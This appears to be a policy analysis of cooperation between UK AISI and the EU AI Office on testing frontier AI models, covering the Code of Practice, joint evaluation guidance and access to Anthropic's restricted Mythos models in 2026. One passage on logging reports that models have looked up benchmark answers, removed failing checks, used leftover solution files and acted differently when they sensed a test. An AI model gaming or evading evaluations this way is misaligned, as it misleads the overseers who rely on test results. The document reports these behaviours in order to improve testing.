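The Code requires a company to bring in qualified, independent evaluators before releasing a model, unless the model is no more dangerous than one already judged safe or the company has searched properly and found nobody suitable. After release, the company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. The company still decides whether the risk is acceptable, and the evaluators do not approve or reject the model, so this outside testing is not quite the certification that UK AISI advised against.

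UK AISI and the Code differ on how long testing should take. UK AISI described three tiers, from automated tests that take a few days to studies with human participants that take several weeks. It would move to a slower tier only if the quicker one produced worrying results. The Code suggests at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, for most kinds of evaluation. UK AISI's approach fits more easily into the few weeks before a release, while the Code gives testers more time to find mistakes in their own work.

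The Code could also bring UK AISI's findings to the EU AI Office without an agreement between the two bodies. Its definition of an independent evaluator does not rule out a foreign government's institute, so a company could presumably rely on UK AISI's tests. The company would then have to include any available report from UK AISI in its submission to the Office, as far as confidentiality allowed. If the company and UK AISI had agreed to keep the findings secret, the Office would not receive them this way.

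The other route is through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. When companies list risks, they must consider relevant information from initiatives that the Office has endorsed for this purpose, and the Code names the Network as an example. If the Network published a finding by UK AISI, a company in California could therefore have to consider it under European rules.

### Where the likeness could come from

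Neither UK AISI nor the EU AI Office appears to have published evidence of a change in its methods that can be traced to the other, which would be the strongest evidence of influence. Such evidence could include successive drafts of the Code showing that British wording entered after a particular meeting, a drafter's account of where a measure came from, or a statement by UK AISI that it had changed a test to fit the Code.

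The timing fits British influence on the Code better than the reverse. UK AISI described its elicitation methods nine months before the Commission published the Code. The drafters wrote that they had taken "international approaches" into account in choosing the four risks, as the AI Act required, but did not say whose. There is almost no evidence that the Code influenced UK AISI. In July 2026, a year after the Code mentioned test-time compute, UK AISI published work on how limits on computing power affect agents' measured abilities. But it presented this as its own finding, and researchers already knew that computing power mattered.

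UK AISI and the Code's drafters may both have drawn on the companies. If so, the closest similarities should concern things the companies were already doing and should use the companies' own words. The safety case fits this fairly well. When UK AISI took up the idea, it noted that Anthropic already planned "affirmative cases" for its more dangerous models and that Google DeepMind used the term "safety case". Companies also had their own workshops with the Code's drafters. The companies are a less likely source for the duty to give outsiders free access to a version of the model with few safeguards.

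This explanation also allows for some British influence. The AI Security Institute had organised a conference to speed up the design of companies' safety frameworks. If the Code's drafters borrowed from those frameworks, some of what they borrowed may have originated with the Institute.

The companies' Seoul commitments on thresholds for dangerous abilities could also explain part of the similarity. UK AISI referred to the Seoul summit when it began to identify such thresholds, and the Code requires companies to set measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. The commitments are at best a partial explanation, because the two texts are similar on elicitation as well as thresholds. Britain also co-hosted the summit, so it is hard to treat the commitments as an influence independent of Britain.

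A small pool of specialists explains more. If this explanation is right, the same ideas should appear in the specialists' own publications, and the same people should have links to both bodies. Anderljung is an example. In October 2024, shortly after the Commission had named him a vice-chair, Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argued in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that companies and regulators should both use safety cases. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which UK AISI had already named as a research partner on the evidence that safety cases need. The idea could have reached the Code through Anderljung's research without anyone at the Office reading a British document.

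The interim edition of the Report links the two lists of risks in a similar way. UK AISI wrote that it had used the Report to decide which risks were critical enough to test for. The Report's chair and its lead writer then helped to draft the Code. The British and European lists may therefore be alike because both derive partly from the Report, and UK AISI had supplied much of the Report's secretariat.

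Details are more useful than general principles for telling these explanations apart. Separating the tasks used to tune a test from those used to score it does not show copying, because UK AISI calls this standard practice in machine learning. Copying would be more likely if the two texts shared an unusual number or mistake. The clearest point where both give figures is the time needed for testing, and those figures differ.

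The small pool is the best-supported explanation for the risks and the safety argument, while the companies and Seoul probably explain much of the thresholds. Much of the advice on elicitation may be what any competent tester would have written in 2025. None of this rules out British influence, which can travel through a shared pool. Zacherl took what he had learned at UK AISI with him when he started work on the Code. But this would be influence through a person who had left, which is different from two institutions learning from each other.

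### Shared blind spots

If the same few specialists shaped both bodies' methods, the two bodies' agreement that a model is safe is weaker evidence than it would be if they had developed their methods independently, because both may overlook the same danger. For example, both might test each model separately and miss the risk that a criminal could divide an attack among three companies' models, each of which looks harmless on its own.

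The Commission could reply that many more people had a say, with more than 1,000 stakeholders involved, including companies, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). The drafters also tried to allow for what they had not thought of. They require open-ended testing to find "unexpected behaviours" and list interactions with other AI models as a possible source of risk, which covers the divided attack at least in principle.

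This is a reasonable answer for the list of risks, because a civil society group taking part in a consultation can see that its subject is missing. Consultation is less likely to reveal a flaw in the design of a test, which few of the 1,000 participants would have had the expertise to notice. The company also decides how to carry out the open-ended testing, and its staff may have learned how to test from the same research.

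The Office's scientific panel could provide a further check. The European Commission allowed no more than three nationals of any one country on the panel and considered gender balance as well as expertise. But the limit on nationality does not ensure that members have varied training. According to the University of Cambridge, five of the panel's 60 members belong or used to belong to the same Cambridge research centre.

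## The Network under British coordination, December 2025 to 2026

In December 2025 the Network's ten members renamed it and made Britain its coordinator. By July 2026 they had published a list of points they agreed on, a list of open questions and their first joint guidance on running tests. The EU AI Office belonged to the Network throughout, but its contribution to this work is hard to determine.

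### A new name and a coordinator

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's "evolving priorities" and the need for the science of testing to keep up with the technology. It also presents public trust as vital to AI adoption, and so to jobs and business growth, but does not mention any specific danger from AI.

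The coordinator has no authority over the other members. UK AISI said its task for 2026 was to lead the effort to turn the members' discussions into detailed guidance.

The new name can be read as a sign that governments were retreating from safety. It could also suggest that the network's members had stopped assessing how dangerous models were and would now assess only how well they performed. Hersey and Yoo (2025) report in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* that a draft document referred to a "re-focus" of the group's priorities. The British institute had dropped "safety" from its name in February 2025, and the American one had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June.

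The other reading is that a neutral name kept all the members involved, above all the United States, which had not taken part in the joint test of July 2025. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) openly states that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". An official could defend work on measurement in those terms more easily than work on safety.

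No member has said publicly that the Americans asked for the change, so the evidence for the second reading is circumstantial. The two readings are compatible, since dropping "safety" may have been a condition of American participation. If so, it was a fairly small concession, because the Network's work on acceptable levels of risk had already stalled after the Paris summit, and the EU AI Office kept both its AI Safety unit and its legal duties.

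### Eight points of agreement

In February 2026 the members published eight points they agreed on. The examples in the right-hand column apply these points to the hacking model from the first section.

| What the members agreed | What a tester of the hacking model might do |
|---|---|
| Set clear objectives before testing | Decide whether the test should show what a skilled attacker could achieve or what an ordinary customer would see |
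| Make evaluations transparent and, in principle, repeatable | Report the prompts, tools and number of attempts, with the reasons for choosing them |
| Estimate performance realistically | Push the model to its limit if the worry is a skilled attacker, and use ordinary settings if it is accidental damage |
| Check quality even when resources are short | Read some transcripts to see whether the mock network broke down |
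| Report each evaluation separately | Avoid averaging 90 percent on a quiz about software flaws and 10 percent on real break-ins into a meaningless 50 |
| Make the main findings easy to understand | Tell a minister plainly whether the model broke in, and keep the technical detail for those who need it |
| Strengthen validity | Give a margin of error and build a mock network that resembles a real company's |
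| Consider languages and cultures | Ask for help with an attack in several languages, because safeguards may work less well in some of them |

Several of these points repeat the 2024 joint statement. The advice on separate reports and plain findings is newer, and useful to officials who have to act on a result. But the members still have not set a level at which a result should cause alarm.

UK AISI and NIST may also have understood the list differently. UK AISI presented it as agreement about evaluations in general. NIST called the points practices for "automated evaluations", in which software or another AI model does the scoring, and noted that they reflected much of CAISI's own work. It is unclear whether the Americans meant the list to cover other kinds of evaluation, such as studies with human participants.

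The members left five questions open. They had not agreed whether to base evaluations on risk models, partly because some tests, such as public benchmarks, are not designed to measure risk. They also disagreed about how flexible a report template should be. The other three questions were what to prioritise when time and money are short, how to test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them, and what information to share.

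### What to share

The Canadian institute took up the last of these in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry, ISED. The institute wants evaluators to be open by default but to withhold three kinds of material: dangerous content, methods of bypassing safeguards, and test questions that could end up in a model's training data. The public gets enough to understand a result, trusted bodies such as governments may get more under suitable controls, and developers may need the full findings to fix their models.

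A research institute can follow this advice fairly easily. Suppose UK AISI finds that the hacking model solves 83 of 100 secret tasks. The institute can show the company how the attacks worked, brief ministers, publish the overall score and keep most of the tasks secret. The company may dispute the result, but it faces no penalty, and UK AISI does not have to prove anything.

If the EU AI Office got the same result and wanted to restrict the model or fine the company, it would have to show the company enough evidence for the company to respond. The company would reasonably want to see the tasks, since faulty tasks distorted some of the scores in the Network's own joint test. But it could then train its next model to pass them, and the Office would need a new test. If the Office refused to share the tasks, the company could argue that it was being punished on secret evidence. The Office could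 ask an independent expert to check the tasks, but the company might not accept the expert's word.

The Office would also have to defend the number. The Canadians calculate that a score of 83 out of 100 has a 95 percent confidence interval of 74 to 89 percent, the range they would expect if the test were repeated with similar questions. If the Office had set its danger limit at 80 percent, this result would not show that the model had exceeded it. At the same success rate, the Office would need more than 600 tasks to rule out a true rate below 80 percent with 95 percent confidence, and it would have to keep them all secret.

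The Canadians name the Network's members among the trusted parties that could receive methods for defeating safeguards. This would allow UK AISI to pass such findings to the EU AI Office. But they do not discuss the Office's power to fine the developer, which is the main reason a company might object.

### The guidance for the Seoul meeting

The members finished their guidance in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is a 20-page document for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test models they did not build. It covers existing automated tests, mostly of what a model can do. It would therefore apply to a set of questions about software flaws that testers put to the hacking model, but not to the model's attack on a mock network, which is a test of an agent. The members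 think many of the same practices would help with agent tests too.

#### Objectives and benchmarks

Evaluators begin by deciding why they are testing, then define exactly what they want to measure and check that the test measures it. For example, "cyber ability" would be too vague to test, while "recognises common flaws in short pieces of code" would be specific enough. The narrower definition would also limit what the evaluators could claim, because a high score would not show that the model could exploit the flaws it recognised.

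They then look for a suitable benchmark and read some of its questions. The members warn against saturated benchmarks, on which all the best models score too highly for the test to separate them. A model may also have seen the questions in training. Automation may also draw evaluators towards abilities that software can easily score and away from those they set out to measure. When another AI model grades the answers, the members want evaluators to compare a sample of its grades with human ones.

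#### Comparability

The members distinguish between how a model produces its answers and how evaluators score them. Scoring should follow the same rules for every model in a comparison. Prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. The British and American reading scores in the Network's first joint test showed how much the choice of prompt can matter.

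Under the members' guidance, evaluators who compare two models must treat refusals by both in the same way, but the guidance does not specify whether a refusal counts as a failure. It also does not prescribe how to combine the results of repeated attempts. The members suggest using an average to measure typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk, and they ask evaluators to record their choice. Martino Lena proposes a similar approach for AI companies, in which a public taxonomy would reveal such choices without dictating them.

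#### Elicitation

Evaluators who keep adjusting their prompts until a model does well on a set of questions will overestimate its ability, because the final prompt suits those questions. The members call this one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. Their solution, for which they cite a UK AISI protocol, is to divide the questions into three groups. Evaluators use two to five questions for first experiments, 70 to 80 percent for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent only for the final score.

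Using questions for experiments and tuning leaves fewer for the final test, which makes the score less precise. With 200 questions, evaluators might use 4 for experiments, 150 for tuning and 46 for the final test. If the model answered 38 of the 46 correctly, or 83 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 69 to 91 percent. The same success rate on all 200 would narrow the interval to about 77 to 88 percent. The members call their split a rule of thumb and accept that a large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning. A regulator that has to prove a model crossed a threshold would probably want to keep more questions for the final test.

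#### Running and logging

The members advise evaluators to start with small trial runs and to use established software such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. They also recommend keeping complete logs of what the model did and how the grader marked it. Evaluators should record the model version, the settings, the exact version of the test code and the company whose servers ran the model, since the same model can perform differently on different servers.

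A good score may also be misleading. Models have looked up benchmark answers online, removed checks that their code was failing and found solution files that testers had left behind. Some behave differently when they notice signs of a test. The members recommend searching the logs for such behaviour and reporting it, but add that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Researchers cannot yet measure this reliably.

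### What the AI Office contributed

The guidance does not credit individual members with particular passages. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, mentions a contribution by the Australian institute, but the AI Office does not appear to have described its own part in detail.

The members' citations suggest that they built mainly on an American draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which CAISI had opened for comment until the end of March 2026. They relied on UK AISI for much of the detail on elicitation, and on both UK AISI and CAISI for much of the detail on reading logs. European work appears in two places. A footnote cites the EU's Code of Practice, which requires evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility, and a passage on limited resources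 cites an article in the journal *Science*.

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to manage risks without holding back innovation. Staff of the AI Office wrote it with colleagues from the Commission's research service (European Commission, *New paper in Science*, 2026). EU law requires the Office to act proportionately, and a company could challenge a demand for excessive testing. UK AISI also has to consider the burden on companies, but mainly because they could stop cooperating.

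These references show that the other members took European work into account, but not that the Office drafted any of the text. The American and British sources are much more prominent.

ISED lists a post by the Office's Safety Unit in the same series as the papers from Canada, France and Singapore. It refers readers to the post on which risks or opportunities a test is meant to examine, a topic close to the open question about risk models. UK AISI named only the three countries' papers in its July announcement. France's paper dealt with priorities, and Singapore's with whole systems.

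### Agents and the use of the guidance

After Seoul the members planned further guidance, particularly on agents. As of December 2026 the Network does not appear to have published any or announced another meeting. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) describes some of the difficulties of testing agents. A customer service agent might claim to have paid a refund when it had not, so testers must compare its statements with its actions. They may also need to give credit for partial success and accept that an open-ended agent can reach the right result in an unexpected way. Singapore and South Korea have run a test of agents together, outside the Network's joint exercises.

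Neither UK AISI nor the AI Office appears to have said publicly that it follows the Network's guidance in its own tests. UK AISI's testers could follow most of it without changing anything, since so much of it came from UK AISI. In October 2026 UK AISI also published its own technical guidance, which *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes as addressing gaps in the training and evaluation of advanced models.

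Meanwhile, in the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the Office sought experts for a workshop, planned for 15 July, on how independent and qualified outside evaluators under the Code of Practice should be. The Network wrote its guidance for evaluators of this kind. The Office has also hired the consultancy Technopolis Group to develop risk models and evaluations for enforcing the AI Act, so it has evidently decided to use risk models without waiting for the Network to agree on them. If the Office required outside evaluators to follow the Network's guidance, which is voluntary for members, following it would become a condition of testing models under the Code.

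## Unequal access to new models in 2026

The Network's joint tests used models that anyone could download, but in 2026 governments worried most about models that companies made available only to a few chosen organisations. UK AISI tested the first of these, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in April, while EU bodies were still asking about it. In September UK AISI didn't get access to a new Anthropic model either, and it became clear that the White House influenced which foreign governments could test American AI.

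### Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because it thought the model could make large cyberattacks more likely. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* describes an inner circle of 12 American technology companies, chosen under the Project Glasswing programme, and another 40 organisations that Anthropic did not name.

UK AISI published its assessment of Mythos Preview in the same month. In its tests, the model became the first to complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The institute could not say whether the model would also succeed against well-defended systems. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the institute had already acted on its findings.

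Politico asked officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies on the continent what they knew about Mythos. Only the German agency, the BSI, confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic. It had learned something about how the model worked but had not been able to test it. The EU's own cybersecurity agency, ENISA, declined to say whether it was in contact with Anthropic. The AI Office held regular talks with Anthropic under the Code of Practice, which Anthropic had signed, but nobody would say whether Mythos came up.

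Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, gave a legal explanation for this: the Act's duties did not yet bind Anthropic because it had not released the model on the market. This is open to some argument, because EU guidelines treat even a company's internal use of a model as a release if that use is essential to a product or service in the EU or affects people's rights there. The Decoder puts more weight on expertise. Anthropic was evidently willing to cooperate with the EU in general, but the EU had no testing body as technically capable as UK AISI, which had recruited researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

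### The Commission asks for access

On 6 May the director of the AI Office, Lucilla Sioli, told a committee of the European Parliament that her staff had talked to Anthropic but had not obtained the model. She also said their analysis had found "significant capabilities". Without access, they must have based that analysis on published results, such as UK AISI's, and on whatever Anthropic had told them. Anthropic declined an invitation to meet members of the Parliament, citing short notice. The same month, 30 members from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen at the Commission, calling for ENISA to get access.

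George Osborne, a former British chancellor and OpenAI's lead negotiator, wrote to the Commission to offer access to a new model that could find and exploit weaknesses in cyber defences. He said the aim was to help European institutions and utilities make sure they were "properly defended". LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, interprets the offer as OpenAI presenting itself as the alternative to its competitor Anthropic.

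The Commission kept seeking access to Mythos, and its officials planned to visit San Francisco on 28 May to ask for it in person, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). In June Anthropic agreed in principle to give ENISA access. But that month the US government also imposed export restrictions that cut off foreign users from two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 in July. The restrictions may explain part of the three months that passed before ENISA could start.

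Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had said in May that the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August. If Caroli was right about the law, the Commission might have struggled to keep that promise, because Anthropic never made Mythos generally available.

### ENISA begins testing

Around 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that ENISA had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, but waited five months for Mythos after Anthropic first announced it.

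As far as is publicly known, both companies gave ENISA access voluntarily. The Next Web calls this one of the first clear examples of the AI Act at work and credits Article 55, but that is doubtful. Article 55 sets out what companies must do about systemic risk. The Commission has the power to test models under Article 92, but it has not announced using that power. ENISA is a separate agency that helps the EU and its member states defend their networks, and it cannot fine AI companies under the Act.

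Neither the Commission nor Anthropic said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received. If the model still had its safeguards, refusals could make it look less capable than it was. It is also unclear what ENISA would do with an alarming finding. It could warn hospitals and power companies, which is close to its normal work, but only the AI Office could begin proceedings against the developer. ENISA does not appear to have said whether the Office sees its results.

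### Mythos 5.1 and the White House

On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved Glasswing partners. The Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not received the model beforehand, and that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations did get it. ENISA did not have Mythos 5.1 either.

At first this could be seen as a single decision. UK AISI had just tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and a Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute was still working closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic". Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, nonetheless called the decision a "worrying precedent". He thought UK AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI, its American counterpart. If so, the whole world is somewhat less safe when only CAISI tests a model than when both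 institutes do.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and notes that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models, and claimed that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". If so, US agencies had presumably finished testing GPT-6 Astra before UK AISI tested it, or the government did not apply the policy to that model.

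According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Stan names only one of the models, Mythos 5.1. When Anthropic announced that model, it said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad, which suggests that the government's wishes played a part from the start.

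The White House soon changed its mind, and on 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give UK AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) notes that neither company, nor Donald Trump's representatives, immediately commented. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, at least 40 days from its release. The reversal allows companies to share their models but does not require them to, and Anthropic does not appear to have announced that it then gave Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI.

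### What UK AISI could pass to Brussels

There is no public evidence that UK AISI gave the AI Office any unpublished findings about Mythos. The Office could read the published assessment in April and learn how far the model got in a simulated attack, but the assessment probably lacked the detail needed to repeat the test or find out which safeguards failed.

One obstacle is UK AISI's agreements with the companies, which presumably limit what it may pass on, since a full account of how Mythos broke into a network would help criminals. The terms do not appear to be public. A company could consent to an exception or hand over the findings itself. The Code of Practice sometimes requires companies to do the latter, but only for models covered by the Act.

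National security is another obstacle to sharing information. Under the partnership that Britain renewed with Canada in October, the two governments will use "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United States, and no EU institution or member state belongs to it. Intelligence allies normally expect a partner to ask before passing their material to anyone else. If UK AISI learned something about a model from American officials, it would probably need their agreement before telling the EU AI Office.

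The AI Office's enforcement role could also make it harder for UK AISI to share findings. Suppose UK AISI found that a simple prompt trick made the hacking model from the first section write working attacks, and told the Office in confidence. Because the Office enforces the law on that model, it could not easily ignore the finding. If the model was on the European market, the Office might demand the company's documents, and the company would soon guess that UK AISI had prompted the demand. The next developer considering whether to lend UK AISI a model would also know what had happened.

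The Office could also share information with UK AISI, but the AI Act limits this. Article 78 allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities outside the EU if they have a suitable confidentiality arrangement. UK AISI is not a regulator, so it may not qualify even with an arrangement in place.

UK AISI could still give the Office the design of a test, the software to run it, or a general warning that several new models can now complete a certain kind of attack, all without naming a company. ENISA or the Office could then run the test on a model it had its own access to, and would own the result.

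### Goodwill and legal power

Many people who follow UK AISI believe that it gets early access because it is not a regulator. Companies that lend it a model receive expert testing from people who cannot punish them for the results. If that is right, UK AISI should keep its distance from the AI Office, and the five-month gap between the British tests of Mythos and ENISA's appears to result from the EU's enforcement powers.

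The details of 2026 fit this argument only partly. ENISA has no power to enforce the AI Act against a developer, yet it still waited five months. OpenAI offered a model to the Commission itself in May, even though the Commission was due to gain enforcement powers in August. After August, OpenAI gave ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of release. So enforcement powers did not prevent the EU from getting access, at least from a company that wanted to please it. UK AISI's skilled staff and record of finding weaknesses probably helped it get access as much as its lack of enforcement powers did.

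Others counter that a government can lose access it has no legal right to. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote after the Mythos 5.1 report that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent safety tests mandatory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, went further and called any British AI strategy that relied on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". He argued that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The White House's request soon supported his view, but its reversal 17 days later shows that the policy is not yet settled.

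UK AISI's loss of access in September demonstrated this weakness. The institute had not obviously offended anyone, and it had no part in the decision that led to the loss. But a British law might not have helped. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a duty to submit models before selling them in Britain would not have covered it. Parliament could impose a broader duty on any developer doing business in the country. An American company would then have to choose between obeying British law and following a request from the White House, and British ministers might not want to force that choice.

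The EU has the same problem with a model that nobody sells in Europe. Its powers are more useful when a company has released a model to European customers but is reluctant to have it examined closely. Britain has no equivalent powers and is not close to getting them. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) noted in March that a private member's bill on AI regulation, introduced in the House of Lords a year earlier, had made no significant progress.

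Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI should rely less on early access. The institute could, for example, help set requirements for private testing firms or research ways to verify what AI agents have done. Most of this work would not require developers' secrets, so it would also be easier to share with the AI Office.

### Agreements with other governments

After UK AISI published its Mythos results, other governments wanted to learn from it. In Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, named France, Germany and Canada as possible partners but did not mention the Commission. She insisted that working with them would not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States.

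During the year, Britain made agreements involving UK AISI with Australia (UK government, *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*), Germany (German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce, *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*), and Canada and Norway (both Cabinet Office).

| Partner | Form and date | Testing | Staff | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Memorandum of understanding, 25 May | Develop best practice together | Opens the door to exchanges | Share insights into model capabilities and research findings |
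| Germany | Joint statement, 2026 | Share best practice, including on cybersecurity | "Novel collaboration between our teams" | Close dialogue and aligned research priorities |
| Canada | Renewed partnership, 13 October | Explore coordinated evaluations | Explore exchanges | Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting |
| Norway | Statement of intent, 12 November | Share best practice, including on cybersecurity | No exchanges mentioned | Share knowledge of capabilities and risks |

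The Canadian partnership goes furthest. Coordinated evaluations could mean dividing the tests for a new model between the two institutes, or having both run the same test and compare results, as the Network did in 2025. The partners also want to develop AI security standards that each can recognise. But they have promised only to "explore" the exchanges and the coordinated evaluations, so it is possible that neither will happen.

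Norway's text is the most cautiously worded about its legal force, with a clause stating that it creates no rights or obligations in international or domestic law. It also covers much more than testing, including computing infrastructure and military AI. A separate declaration with Ukraine in August, the Prime Minister's Office's *Joint Declaration of Intent* (2026), concerns defence policy more than UK AISI's work.

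Australia and Canada, the two governments that discussed staff exchanges with Britain, belong to the Five Eyes, while Germany and Norway do not. Four agreements are too few to prove that membership matters, but it could plausibly matter because a visiting tester at UK AISI would be much more useful with access to sensitive results. That access is easier to arrange for someone whose government already shares intelligence with Britain.

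None of the four governments was promised access to unreleased models or to a developer's confidential results. UK AISI still has no published agreement with the AI Office, but much of what the four governments did get, such as shared best practice and regular talks about new capabilities, would be just as harmless in one.

### Berlin before Brussels

Only one of the four partners, Germany, belongs to the EU, so the agreements are limited evidence that Britain prefers to work with member states. But the German agreement shows that British officials could settle terms with one EU government while they had none with the Commission's AI Office.

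Germany's AI Safety and Security Institute could be a partner of the same kind. It can exchange methods with UK AISI without raising the suspicion that an enforcement case will follow, because only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, described the cooperation as "open by design" and said that it reflected Germany's membership of the EU and the AI Office's competences, meaning that Germany had not promised the UK anything only the Commission could grant.

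Security is also a reason for UK AISI to work with national governments rather than EU bodies. Under the EU's treaties, national security remains the responsibility of each member state. UK AISI has worked more closely with defence and security officials since its change of name, and their counterparts in Germany and Norway work for national governments. The German statement therefore includes the interior ministry, and the Norwegian one involves both countries' national cybersecurity authorities.

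The format of an agreement may also matter. Two ministers can sign a short statement of intent at a conference, as Narayan and his Norwegian counterpart did in November, whereas agreements between the UK and the Commission tend to become part of a larger negotiation about food, fish or students. The Commission's arrangement with Ofcom is an exception.

If Britain's agreements with member states work well, the AI Office could learn British methods indirectly. A German tester who has learned how UK AISI elicits a model's abilities can describe this to colleagues in Brussels, as long as the details are not confidential. This would be slower than a direct exchange, and UK AISI would have no say in how the Office used the information.

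### The September call

While the White House was restricting UK AISI, other governments were asking for mandatory tests. On 22 September the Dutch government published a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", backed by leaders and ministers from 21 countries and by the European Commission. Its supporters wanted testing before release to be mandatory, and wanted companies to give qualified outside experts enough access to judge the risks. They also wanted governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to consider a new international body that could check compliance.

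Britain did not sign the call. *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists it among the absent AI powers, together with the United States, China, France, Japan and India. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission, and the leaders of Australia, Germany, Canada and Norway also signed. Every government with which Britain made one of the four agreements therefore supported the call.

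This seems odd at first, because mandatory testing before release would give UK AISI the legal footing it lacks. The British government does not appear to have explained its decision. Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, and he may have thought this would be easier if Britain had not taken a side. He also met Trump at the UN on the day the Dutch published the call, and a demand for mandatory tests of American models would have been awkward at that meeting.

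By 11 October the British position had moved closer to the call. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that the government was preparing to push for tougher security and for international regulation. The government had not necessarily accepted a new international body or a legal duty to test.

### The Paris Call

Neither Britain nor the EU signed the next declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which the French president, Emmanuel Macron, presented on 9 November. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it, as did ten companies. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral among them. The London company Synthesia also signed.

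Much of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) concerns the work that UK AISI and the AI Office do. The signatories first commit to a "common framework for the evaluation and risk management of frontier models", with shared technical standards, tools and methods. The Network, with Britain as coordinator, had published guidance on methods four months earlier, and the Code of Practice already contained a framework for managing risk. The signatories said they would build on existing frameworks, so the new one need not compete with either.

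The EU had less reason than most to sign the Paris Call because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had already signed its Code of Practice. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacked means of enforcement, and the signatories did not agree on shared limits for risk. Britain's reason may again have been the G20. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported after the Paris meeting that London wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027.

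The Commission signed the September declaration and Britain did not, but they took the same position in November. France took the opposite position to the Commission both times, yet its institute and the AI Office still work together in the Network. The two declarations therefore do not show that Britain and the EU disagree about testing.

### November and December

At their summit in Brussels on 20 November, Britain and the EU undertook to strengthen cooperation on AI and to promote its safe and responsible development ahead of Britain's G20 presidency, according to Edwicker (2026), in *FAQ*. They also intend to launch a Digital Partnership early in 2027, covering AI, digital wallets and online safety. Edwicker mentions neither UK AISI nor the AI Office, but the partnership would be an obvious place for a working arrangement between the two if officials wanted one.

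The companies continued to make voluntary promises. LaCasse reported on 4 December, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the signatories of the Dumfries House Principles. These ten principles for responsible development followed a meeting with King Charles in Scotland. Google had not joined the Paris Call a month earlier. As of December 2026, the White House does not appear to have repeated its request to keep models from UK AISI.
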